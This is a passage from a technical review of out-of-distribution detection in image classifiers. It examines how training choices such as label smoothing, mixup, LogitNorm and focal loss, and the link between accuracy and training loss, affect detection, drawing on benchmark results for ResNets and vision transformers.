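Their argument for mixup is weaker. It uses an approximation to the mixup loss and assumes that a certain expression is never negative. With two classes and a confidence of 0.99, that expression equals about −0.04, so the proof does not cover confident predictions. However, their measurements on ImageNet-200 show that mixup lowers the largest logits.

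Smaller logits can harm the maximum-logit ranking only if some inputs lose a larger proportion than others. Let $s_{\text{ID}}$ and $s_{\text{OOD}}$ be the largest logits of a random ID input and a random OOD input under ordinary training, and let $r_{\text{ID}}$ and $r_{\text{OOD}}$ be the fractions by which the new training method reduces them. The new AUROC is

$$\Pr\big[(1-r_{\text{ID}})\,s_{\text{ID}} \,\ge\, (1-r_{\text{OOD}})\,s_{\text{OOD}}\big]$$

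Xiong and colleagues also show that this cannot exceed the original AUROC if $r_{\text{ID}}$ is larger than $r_{\text{OOD}}$ and ID inputs have non-negative largest logits. Suppose the largest logit is 10 for a cat and 8 for a house number. If both fall by 30%, to 7 and 5.6, the cat still ranks higher. If the cat's falls by 40% and the house number's by 20%, to 6 and 6.4, the house number ranks higher.

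On ImageNet-200, label smoothing and mixup reduced the largest logits proportionally more for ID images than for OOD images. The proposition explains why this lowers AUROC, but not why the reduction is larger for ID images. A likely reason is that the smoothed targets apply only to training images, which are ID, so any effect on OOD images is indirect.

*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a related explanation. Some detection methods train the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for known outliers. Label smoothing trains it to spread some probability over the classes for familiar images too, which makes them look more like outliers. In the paper's experiments, label smoothing worsened detection at every strength, even though it improved accuracy and calibration.

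Mixup may also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. An even blend of a cat and a truck is not a normal example of either class, and Xiong and colleagues found that the maximum logit separates such blends poorly from real OOD images. After mixup training, the maximum logit also separated the blends less well from ordinary ID images. A network that gives blends and ordinary images similar scores will probably give other unfamiliar inputs similar scores too.

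### Features survive better than logits

In the ImageNet-200 experiments, label smoothing lowered AUROC by 3.0 points when the detection score was the maximum logit, but by only 0.3 points when it was based on nearest-neighbour distances. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that label smoothing improves nearest-neighbour detection. It argues that smoothing draws the features of each class together faster than it draws different classes together, which could help detection for the same reason that neural collapse does.

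Xiong and colleagues found instead that label smoothing slightly lowered the average nearest-neighbour AUROC on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, and lowered it by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100. But they also found that label smoothing damages the features much less than the logits.

This suggests a repair that Xiong and colleagues call AugDelete. It passes the training images through the network once, stores their features, and retrains only the last layer on those features, using the original labels without smoothing or mixup. This takes little computation, and 20% to 30% of the training images are enough for the full benefit.

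The table shows the average AUROC for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Score | Older weights | Newer weights | Newer weights with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.6% | 77.0% | 81.6% |
| Maximum logit | 83.0% | 72.8% | 83.1% |
| Energy score | 82.7% | 52.9% | 81.8% |
| ASH | 84.0% | 53.5% | 81.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% |

With the newer weights, the energy score is barely better than guessing, while softmax confidence still works fairly well. This is probably because the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by more when confidence is lower, by 0.1 at a confidence of 0.9 and by 2.3 at a confidence of 0.1. The extra amount can lift uncertain, unfamiliar images above familiar ones when the maximum logits are small and close together, but it hardly matters when they are large and well separated.

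AugDelete restores the maximum logit's original AUROC and lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points. The maximum logit's FPR95 recovers only partly, falling from 84.8% with the newer weights to 63.1% after AugDelete, compared with 53.0% with the older weights. On ImageNet-200, AugDelete recovered only 0.9 of the 3.0 points lost to label smoothing, so some of the damage must be in the features.

Retraining the last layer with ordinary cross-entropy also removes the floor and should lower the cross-entropy on the original labels, whereas Unleashing Mask raises it. Both can improve detection, which is hard to explain if the improvement comes from a higher loss.

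RegMixup can also make mixup less harmful during training. It adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss on unblended images, rather than using the mixup loss alone. Xiong and colleagues found that, at its best setting on ImageNet-200, RegMixup kept AUROC at 87.0% and raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.6%, but AUROC fell to about 82% with lighter blending. In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that RegMixup improved detection with softmax confidence on ImageNet-200 but worsened it with ASH.

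Xiong and colleagues' own training method, AugRevise, leaves out label smoothing and adds a further term that encourages higher logits for ordinary images than for blends. It reached an AUROC of 87.9% on ImageNet-200, which fell to 87.2% when they put label smoothing back in.

### Logit normalisation

Logit normalisation, or LogitNorm, prevents the network from making all its logits larger to lower its loss. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* after tracking the length of the logit vector, $\lVert z\rVert = \sqrt{z_1^2 + \dots + z_C^2}$, during training. For a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the average length kept growing for both CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers.

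LogitNorm divides the logits by their length and by a small constant $\tau$, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$\ell_{\text{LN}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}$$

For the cat with logits 3, 1 and 0, the logit vector has length 3.16. Doubling the logits also doubles this length, so the loss stays the same. The network can lower the loss only by changing the vector's direction, which means changing the logits relative to one another. After training, the detector uses the logits without normalisation, so their length can still affect the score.

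In the first results, the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 49.5% to 15.7% with softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, and AUROC rose from 91.6% to 96.9%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 79.8% to 58.5%. Accuracy stayed about the same. The energy score had a much better baseline on CIFAR-10, and its FPR95 fell less, from 26.8% to 19.1%. All six datasets contained textures, house numbers or scenes, so these results concern far-OOD detection.

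Later comparisons confirm the far-OOD gains but not a general improvement. The table shows AUROC for softmax confidence in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

| Training data | Near-OOD, ordinary | Near-OOD, LogitNorm | Far-OOD, ordinary | Far-OOD, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 82.7% | 90.1% | 93.0% |
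| ImageNet | 76.0% | 74.6% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Far-OOD detection improved on all four datasets, but near-OOD detection improved only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, changing the score helped more than changing the loss. ASH on the ordinary network had an AUROC of 95.7% for far-OOD detection and 78.2% for near-OOD detection.

LogitNorm also works less well with some scores. In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues found that it raised the AUROC of softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 from 90.7% to 96.0%. But on DenseNet with DICE, a detector that ignores the less important weights in the last layer, LogitNorm did worse than ordinary training. Their own method, which normalises the features instead of the logits, raised the AUROC of softmax confidence to 96.5%. Like LogitNorm, it drops the normalisation when scoring an input. Without normalisation, the features of ID images had an average length close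 to 1, compared with 0.15 for OOD images, and normalising them would have erased this difference.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, attribute LogitNorm's problem with other scores to its features, which vary in only a few directions and so leave less information for other detectors to use. Their version, ELogitNorm, replaces the length of the logit vector with the average distance from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others. On ImageNet, it raised far-OOD AUROC to 93.2% and near-OOD AUROC to 76.9%, slightly above ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, near-OOD detection remained slightly worse than with ordinary training.

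### Does LogitNorm work by keeping the loss high?

Normalised logits have a fixed length, so the LogitNorm loss cannot reach zero exactly. Wei and colleagues prove that it satisfies

$$\ell_{\text{LN}} \;\ge\; \log\!\big(1 + (C-1)\,e^{-2/\tau}\big)$$

With ten classes and $\tau = 1$, this bound is 0.80, a substantial floor. But they use $\tau = 0.04$ for CIFAR-10, which gives

$$\log(1 + 9e^{-50}) \approx 2 \times 10^{-21}$$

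The network cannot quite reach this value, because the bound allows every normalised logit to be as large as possible at once, which their fixed total length rules out. The lowest loss it can reach comes from making all nine wrong logits equal:

$$\log\!\big(1 + 9e^{-\sqrt{10/9}/0.04}\big) \approx 3 \times 10^{-11}$$

This lower bound on the loss is effectively zero. Wei and colleagues chose a low temperature partly because a high bound makes training difficult, so LogitNorm does not work by keeping its training loss high.

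The ELogitNorm loss has no positive lower bound. If training doubles the last layer's weights and biases, the logits double, but the distances to the class boundaries stay the same. The loss on correctly classified images can therefore keep falling towards zero. Even so, ELogitNorm detects out-of-distribution images better than LogitNorm in most of Ding and colleagues' comparisons.

After training, a LogitNorm network has a high ordinary cross-entropy, because its unnormalised logits are short and softmax gives low probabilities even when the prediction is right. Wei and colleagues also tried to get short logits more simply, by adding a penalty on their length to the ordinary loss. The table compares the three networks on CIFAR-10. The lowest possible cross-entropy follows from the average logit length, and AUROC is the average for softmax confidence over the six OOD datasets.

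| Training loss | Logit length, CIFAR-10 | Logit length, house numbers | Lowest possible cross-entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.80 | 10.91 | 0.00001 | 91.6% |
| Length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 0.80 | 73.3% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 1.06 | 96.9% |

The length penalty and LogitNorm both leave the network with a high ordinary cross-entropy, but the penalty ruins detection and LogitNorm improves it. This is because LogitNorm makes the logits of CIFAR-10 images three times as long as those of the unfamiliar images, which are house numbers, while the penalty shrinks both to nearly the same length.

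### Focal loss and other training objectives

Focal loss changes how strongly each example affects training, instead of changing its label:

$$\ell_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y$$

Under focal loss with $\gamma = 3$, an image with a probability of 0.9 on the correct class has a loss of 0.0001, compared with 0.105 under cross-entropy. Such images therefore have little effect on the weights, and cross-entropy tends to stay higher than when the network is trained on it directly, although focal loss can still approach zero.

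The evidence on detection is too inconsistent to support a conclusion. *AdaFocal* (2022) introduces a version of focal loss that adapts $\gamma$ to improve calibration. It compares several losses on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images. ResNet-110 had an AUROC of 90.3% with focal loss and 61.7% with cross-entropy, while a wide residual network had 90.9% with focal loss and 96.8% with cross-entropy.

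The 61.7% is suspiciously low, since every other loss in the comparison did better on ResNet-110. Label smoothing likewise raises AUROC on ResNet-110, to 68.7%, but lowers it on the wide network, to 84.6%. The *AdaFocal* experiments also could not reproduce the 96.7% that earlier work had reported for focal loss on ResNet-110.

In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared cross-entropy more carefully with three quite different objectives. For each objective, they trained ResNet-18 five times and chose the settings without using the OOD test images.

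Triplet loss compares an image $a$ with an image $p$ of the same class and an image $n$ of another class, using the squared distances $D$ between their features:

$$\ell_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; D(a,p) - D(a,n) + 1\big)$$

Prototype loss draws each image's features towards a learned centre for its class and away from the other centres. Average-precision loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all other images. The table shows near-OOD AUROC followed by far-OOD AUROC.

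| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2% / 91.0% | 80.9% / 80.5% | 83.5% / 91.2% |
| Prototype | 87.9% / 91.3% | 80.0% / 79.9% | 80.8% / 89.7% |
| Triplet | 88.9% / 92.3% | 77.0% / 80.5% | 74.4% / 84.7% |
| Average precision | 88.8% / 92.3% | 79.3% / 77.7% | 82.5% / 90.5% |

Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most consistent choice. Triplet and average-precision losses did better on CIFAR-10, but cross-entropy was clearly better on ImageNet-200. Triplet loss also had poor accuracy on the larger datasets, reaching 69.0% on CIFAR-100 compared with 77.1% for cross-entropy.

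Triplet loss, unlike cross-entropy, can reach exactly zero with finite features. Once the negative example $n$ is far enough from the anchor, the triplet no longer affects the weights. Yet training with triplet loss does not consistently improve out-of-distribution detection over cross-entropy. This suggests that poor detection is not mainly caused by cross-entropy continuing to fall as confidence rises.

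However, this comparison is only indirect evidence about the effect of the loss, because the detection score changed with the objective. Triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image, while the others used softmax confidence or how evenly the network spread its probability over the classes. Genç and colleagues acknowledge that they compared pairs of objectives and scores.

### The value of the loss and the way it is held up

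Xiong and colleagues also varied the strength of label smoothing on ImageNet-200, which tests more directly whether the loss level matters. The table shows the cross-entropy on the original labels for a network that exactly matches its smoothed targets, along with the measured accuracy and the average AUROC of the maximum logit.

| Smoothing strength | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
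| Cross-entropy at the targets | 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 2.90 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 75.3% |
| AUROC | 87.0% | 84.0% | 84.5% | 84.7% | 81.3% |

They take this to show that stronger smoothing does more harm. That holds at the extreme setting of 0.95, but AUROC rose slightly between settings of 0.1 and 0.5, while the target cross-entropy increased almost sevenfold. Using label smoothing at all mattered much more than how high it held the loss.

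A positive training loss is therefore by itself a poor predictor of how well a model detects unfamiliar images. It can result from lower confidence on familiar images, which tends to hurt detection, or from shorter logit vectors for every input, which may not affect detection at all. It can also accompany a change that lowers the scores of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones, as in LogitNorm.

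This is a particular concern for iFlood, the version of flooding that holds each example's loss at the same level. With ten classes and a flood level of 0.094, iFlood pushes the probability of the correct class towards 0.91 for every training image, as does label smoothing with a strength of 0.1. Results for label smoothing are therefore the closest available evidence of how iFlood would affect detection, and they suggest that it may weaken detection with scores based on logits.

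The two methods treat the wrong classes differently. Label smoothing sets the same target for "dog" and "truck" when the image shows a cat, even if the cat looks like a dog. iFlood lets the network divide the remaining probability in any way. Training one network with each method at the same target of 0.91, then comparing their logits and features on OOD images, would show whether the even split is what harms OOD detection or whether limiting confidence on familiar images is enough to harm it.

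## Comparisons across many trained models

The more accurate of torchvision's two ResNet-50 networks is worse at detecting unfamiliar images. This conflicts with a common belief that better classifiers are also better detectors. The belief comes from comparisons of many separately trained networks, and later comparisons with tighter controls suggest that it holds only to a limited extent.

### Why better classifiers seemed to be better detectors

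*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested how well networks detect images from classes held back from training. For example, a network might learn six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then have to flag images of the other four. The researchers trained a small network with three methods on several such tasks, ranging from handwritten digits to 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

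Part of that correlation probably comes from differences between the datasets. Digits are easy to classify and unfamiliar digits are fairly easy to flag, while Tiny ImageNet is harder in both respects. Pooling results from the two produces a correlation even if every classifier is equally good for its dataset.

A second test avoided this problem by using only networks that classify the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Vaze and colleagues tested publicly available networks of several designs on two sets of 1,000 other classes, a "hard" set that resembles the training classes and an "easy" set that resembles them less. The correlation was 0.88 for the hard set and 0.63 for the easy set. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both. But networks within one family differ mainly in size, so the ResNet result is weak evidence of what happens when the training changes.

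They also improved the small network's training on Tiny ImageNet, with changes including more epochs, stronger augmentation and label smoothing, and both accuracy and detection improved. This is evidence against a general rule that longer training harms detection, although the comparison covers only finished networks and not checkpoints from during training.

Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that cross-entropy is lowest, on average, when predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A network that minimised it on unlimited data would therefore be perfectly calibrated. If more accurate networks come closer to this ideal, their low confidence should be a better sign that an image is unfamiliar. But calibration concerns only familiar inputs, and the argument doesn't cover training towards zero loss on limited data.

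Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, compared 525 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Detection performance again correlated positively with accuracy. It also correlated with how well a network's confidence ranked its correct predictions above its mistakes.

Galil and colleagues found that knowledge distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, consistently improved detection. Like label smoothing, distillation typically sets the target for the correct class below 1, but it divides the rest according to which classes the other network treats as similar. If label smoothing is harmful because it divides the rest evenly, distillation could avoid that harm while keeping the loss above zero.

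### Between networks and within one run

Zhu and colleagues say their epoch-60 finding is compatible with these correlations, even though their network became more accurate as its detection got worse. The correlations compare different finished networks, while their finding follows one network during training. Suppose network A's accuracy rises from 92% to 94% late in training while its AUROC falls from 94% to 92%, and network B's accuracy rises from 91% to 93% while its AUROC falls from 90% to 88%. At the end of training, A is both more accurate and better at detection than B, but both networks were better detectors earlier.

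Zhu and colleagues support this with two architectures trained on CIFAR-10. They use networks fine-tuned with Unleashing Mask instead of earlier checkpoints, and they use the energy score for detection.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101, ordinary | 94.01% | 92.07% | 42.69% |
| WRN-40-4, ordinary | 93.86% | 87.69% | 58.47% |
| DenseNet-101, fine-tuned | 92.80% | 93.73% | 33.29% |
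| WRN-40-4, fine-tuned | 92.68% | 91.74% | 40.40% |

The logic is sound, but two architectures are weak evidence for a trend between networks. Their accuracies differ by only 0.15 points, within the variation between runs, and the designs differ in many other ways. The fine-tuned WRN-40-4 also has a lower FPR95 than the ordinary DenseNet-101, although it is less accurate.

Their comparison of remedies for overfitting offers a better test, because it includes seven separately trained versions of DenseNet-101. In order of accuracy, they are:

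| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate of 0.5 | 75.31% | 83.29% |
| Dropout rate of 0.4 | 82.55% | 84.29% |
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 88.53% | 86.78% |
| Dropout rate of 0.3 | 90.05% | 90.52% |
| Weight decay of 0.01 | 92.07% | 90.86% |
| Standard | 93.67% | 92.72% |
| Weight decay of 0.001 | 94.26% | 90.68% |

AUROC rises with accuracy across the first six networks and then drops by two points for the most accurate one. A drop in a single network could easily be due to chance, but a much larger study found the same pattern.

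### Fifty-six versions of ResNet-50

Krumpl and colleagues point out that the earlier studies mixed architectures and tested only a few detectors. A larger network may be better at both classification and detection, which would hide any harm from the way it was trained. They therefore kept the architecture and training data fixed and compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways.

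One of the 56 networks is the ordinary baseline, with an accuracy of 76.19%. Fifteen come from a collection built for adversarial training, 22 were trained with various kinds of data augmentation, and seven first learned features by comparing images with one another. Ten use modern training recipes that combine many changes, and the last has convolutional filters frozen at random values. None had been tuned for OOD detection. The researchers applied 21 post-hoc detectors to each network and tested them on eight OOD datasets, from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic noise.

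The rank correlation between accuracy and out-of-distribution detection is 1 if a more accurate network always detects better, −1 if it always detects worse, and 0 if there is no consistent tendency. It was 0.38 among networks up to the baseline's accuracy, −0.082 among those at or above it, and 0.04 across all the networks.

A correlation of −0.082 is very weak, and it is statistically significant only because the calculation covers thousands of combinations of network, detector and dataset. An engineer choosing between two networks above the baseline can learn almost nothing from their accuracy about how a particular detector will do on a particular kind of unfamiliar image.

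Averaging each network's AUROC over the detectors and datasets before calculating the correlation shows a clearer pattern than pooling all those combinations. The correlation is then 0.76 up to the baseline and −0.58 above it. So above the baseline, more accurate networks tended to have lower average AUROCs, though this tendency is almost invisible in individual results.

The rise comes largely from adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. The most strongly adversarial network had an accuracy of 54.55%, and its average AUROC was 70.62%, compared with the baseline's 89.07%. Within each of the other three large groups, Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and detection. The decline appears only when networks from different groups are pooled, which suggests that it depends on the training recipes and not on accuracy itself.

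### Which recipes lower detection

The table shows ten of the networks, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and datasets. Timm is a library of pretrained networks, and A1h, A2 and A3 are three of its training recipes.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.19% | 3.62% | 89.07% |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.37% | 6.53% | 79.02% |
| Timm A3 | 77.45% | 6.60% | 79.07% |
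| AutoAugment | 77.52% | 2.74% | 89.54% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 20.40% | 84.13% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 1.88% | 89.72% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 18.79% | 79.65% |
| Timm A2 | 79.86% | 8.77% | 86.74% |
| Timm A1h | 80.15% | 43.78% | 75.69% |
| Torchvision, newer | 80.92% | 41.27% | 74.33% |

Five of these networks have accuracies between 77.3% and 77.7%, yet their AUROC ranges from 79.0% to 89.7%. The networks trained with AugMix and AutoAugment, which change images but not their labels, detect slightly better than the baseline. Those trained with Mixup and CutMix, which blend labels as well as images, do worse. Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern when they added these changes one at a time on ImageNet-200.

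Supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, gave one of the worst results. This also suggests that tighter classes do not always help, although one network is too few to be sure.

Krumpl and colleagues do not report training loss, but we can infer something about it from the calibration errors. The newer torchvision network is wrong on 19.08% of test images. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can add at most 19.08 points to its calibration error, so at least 22 of the 41 points must come from underconfidence. A network this unsure about familiar images probably has a training loss well above zero. The same reasoning applies to timm A1h.

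These are the two worst detectors among the networks at or above the baseline's accuracy. If their training losses were high, the decline in detection at the top of the accuracy range fits better with the finding that label smoothing and label mixing damage the logits, and it is not evidence that a low loss harms detection.

The logits support this. With iNaturalist as the OOD set, the FPR95 of the maximum logit was 30.6% for the baseline, 57.7% for mixup, 70.9% for CutMix and 77.5% for the newer torchvision network. The feature vectors got shorter in the same order, and the baseline's were on average 2.9 times as long as the torchvision network's.

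Within each of two sets of networks, the networks differ mainly in how long they trained. PixMix, which blends training images with patterns such as fractals, had an AUROC of 88.1% after 90 epochs and 87.3% after 180. MoCo v3, which learns features without labels before the classifier is trained, improved from 84.1% after 100 epochs to 85.3% after 300 and 85.6% after 1,000.

The PixMix result is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' claim, but the drop is under a point and comes from one network at each training length. The MoCo result is in the opposite direction, but it is a weaker test of the claim because most of the extra training used no class labels and so did not push the classification loss towards zero.

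### Why the detector matters so much

Krumpl and colleagues found that the type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of a particular network with a particular detector for another 21%. The choice of network alone accounted for 10%, and the choice of detector alone for 7%.

ReAct, a detector that clips unusually large activations, had an FPR95 on the iNaturalist images of 16.8% with the baseline network but 88.6% with the newer torchvision network. Modern training recipes change the activation pattern that ReAct relies on. GRAM, which compares activation patterns at several depths with those seen in training, was much steadier. Its AUROC across the networks averaged only 1.7 points below its result with the baseline network.

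Detectors also differ in how much they gain from accuracy, partly for a simple arithmetical reason. If a network classifies a share $a$ of ID inputs correctly, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first term compares OOD inputs with correctly classified ID inputs, and the second compares them with misclassified ones. If the two values for softmax confidence stayed at their averages of 90.7% and 67.7% while accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, the overall AUROC would rise from 81.5% to 86.1%, even if the network became no better at recognising unfamiliar images. The same rise in accuracy would add one point for the nearest-neighbour score, whose two values are 89.1% and 84.0%, and nothing for GRAM, whose values are both 89.7%.

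This helps explain why early studies based on softmax confidence found such a strong link with accuracy. It is only part of the explanation, because Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall in correctly classified images alone.

### Fitting wrong labels

A network that fits every training label has to memorise the wrong ones too. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, studied how this affects detection. They trained three architectures on 22 sets of labels, four of them clean and the rest with up to about 40% errors. Some errors came from human annotators or shopping websites, and others were artificial. Three random seeds and two checkpoints per run gave 396 classifiers, which they tested with 20 detectors.

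With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC across all the classifiers and detectors fell by more than five points. The next table shows the best result for each detector, out of 18 classifiers per set of labels, when human annotators made the errors.

| Detector | Clean labels | 9% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 91.3% | 85.2% | 82.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6% | 90.1% | 86.3% |
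| GRAM | 94.5% | 89.5% | 88.6% |

At the same error rate, human and random labeling mistakes led to similar accuracy, but random mistakes weakened out-of-distribution detection more. The researchers suggest that human mistakes cluster on confusing images, so a network can learn which images to be unsure about. They think random mistakes, which could affect any image, make the network less confident about all of them.

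Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also compared an early and a late checkpoint from each run, which makes their study unusually relevant to Zhu and colleagues' claim. The early checkpoint was the one with the best accuracy on correctly labelled validation images, and the late one came after a fixed number of epochs, long enough for training to converge. Almost all the detectors worked better with the early checkpoint.

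This supports stopping before a network has memorised wrong labels, but it less clearly supports stopping early when the labels are right. Late training on wrong labels usually lowers test accuracy, so classification and detection can get worse together. In Zhu and colleagues' run, the labels were clean and accuracy was still improving, and choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy did not reliably help. Most of the 22 label sets contain errors, so the overall advantage of early checkpoints may come mainly from those sets.

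The two situations may still be similar, because a bird labelled "truck" is an extreme case of an atypical example. If memorising it makes unfamiliar images look familiar, memorising unusual but correctly labelled images could do the same to a lesser degree. Testing this would require the early and late results for the clean label sets alone, and the training loss at each checkpoint.

### Vision transformers

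The studies by Krumpl and colleagues and by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues rely mostly or partly on convolutional networks. In *How to train your ViT for OOD detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) examined 296 vision transformers that classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some were trained only on those classes. Others were first trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, or started from CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text. Müller and Hein tested OOD detection on NINCO, a set of photographs checked by hand to exclude the ImageNet classes, and on simple synthetic images that should be easy to reject.

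For transformers trained only on the 1,000 classes, accuracy correlated strongly with how well the maximum logit detected the NINCO photographs (rank correlation 0.88). Stronger augmentation, dropout and, to a lesser extent, weight decay improved both accuracy and detection. These changes also make the training data harder to fit, so the better detectors may well have had higher training losses. If so, accuracy, detection and training loss rose together, and their effects cannot be separated using this correlation.

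Krumpl and colleagues tested four vision transformers and found that they were more accurate but no better at out-of-distribution detection. This result is an average over 21 detectors and eight datasets, so it is compatible with the strong correlation, which applies to one detector on one kind of data.

With Mahalanobis distance, higher accuracy did not reliably go with better detection on the easy images. Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k gave the best results in the study on NINCO, with false positive rates below 30%. Yet some of the most accurate ones, with accuracy over 84%, wrongly accepted between 20% and 80% of the synthetic images, while others with only 79% accuracy accepted almost none.

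The learning rate during fine-tuning accounted for much of the difference between networks. At 0.01, most of these networks rejected nearly all the synthetic images. At 0.03, every one of them accepted at least 30%, although their accuracy could be just as high. Networks pretrained with stronger weight decay also did better on the synthetic images. Müller and Hein suggest that weight decay gives the features a useful structure and that a low learning rate preserves it.

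Their best results on NINCO need some caution because the 21,000 classes used for pretraining may have included some of the things a network later had to flag as unfamiliar. Vaze and colleagues noted this problem with their own vision transformer, whose pretraining data included the "unfamiliar" classes.

### Accuracy is a poor substitute for training loss

None of these comparisons seems to relate detection to final training loss, and accuracy is not a substitute for that loss. Longer training often raises accuracy and lowers the loss, while label smoothing can raise accuracy but keeps the loss high. Two networks with the same accuracy may therefore have very different losses, and a correlation between accuracy and detection could hide opposite effects.

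Most of the networks are also fully trained. Krumpl and colleagues' correlations could be exactly the same even if each of their 56 networks had been a better detector two-thirds of the way through its training. The decline they found at high accuracy is therefore a different phenomenon from the late decline within a single run, even though both involve accurate networks with poor detection.

Modern training recipes also change many things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected out-of-distribution detection. Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, which rules out architecture as an explanation but doesn't separate the effects of the changes within each recipe.

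Many of the networks are public, so researchers could fill part of the gap with little computation. Running each network once over the unaltered training images, with their original labels, would give every network's cross-entropy on the same scale. Losses recorded during training would not be comparable, because a loss on blended images with blended labels measures something different from a loss on ordinary ones.

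That would still leave only one point per network. A stronger design would train several networks with each recipe and save a checkpoint whenever this common measure of loss first fell to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and so on. These networks would show both whether detection gets worse as the loss falls within a run and whether, among networks trained with the same recipe, those that finish with a lower loss are worse detectors.
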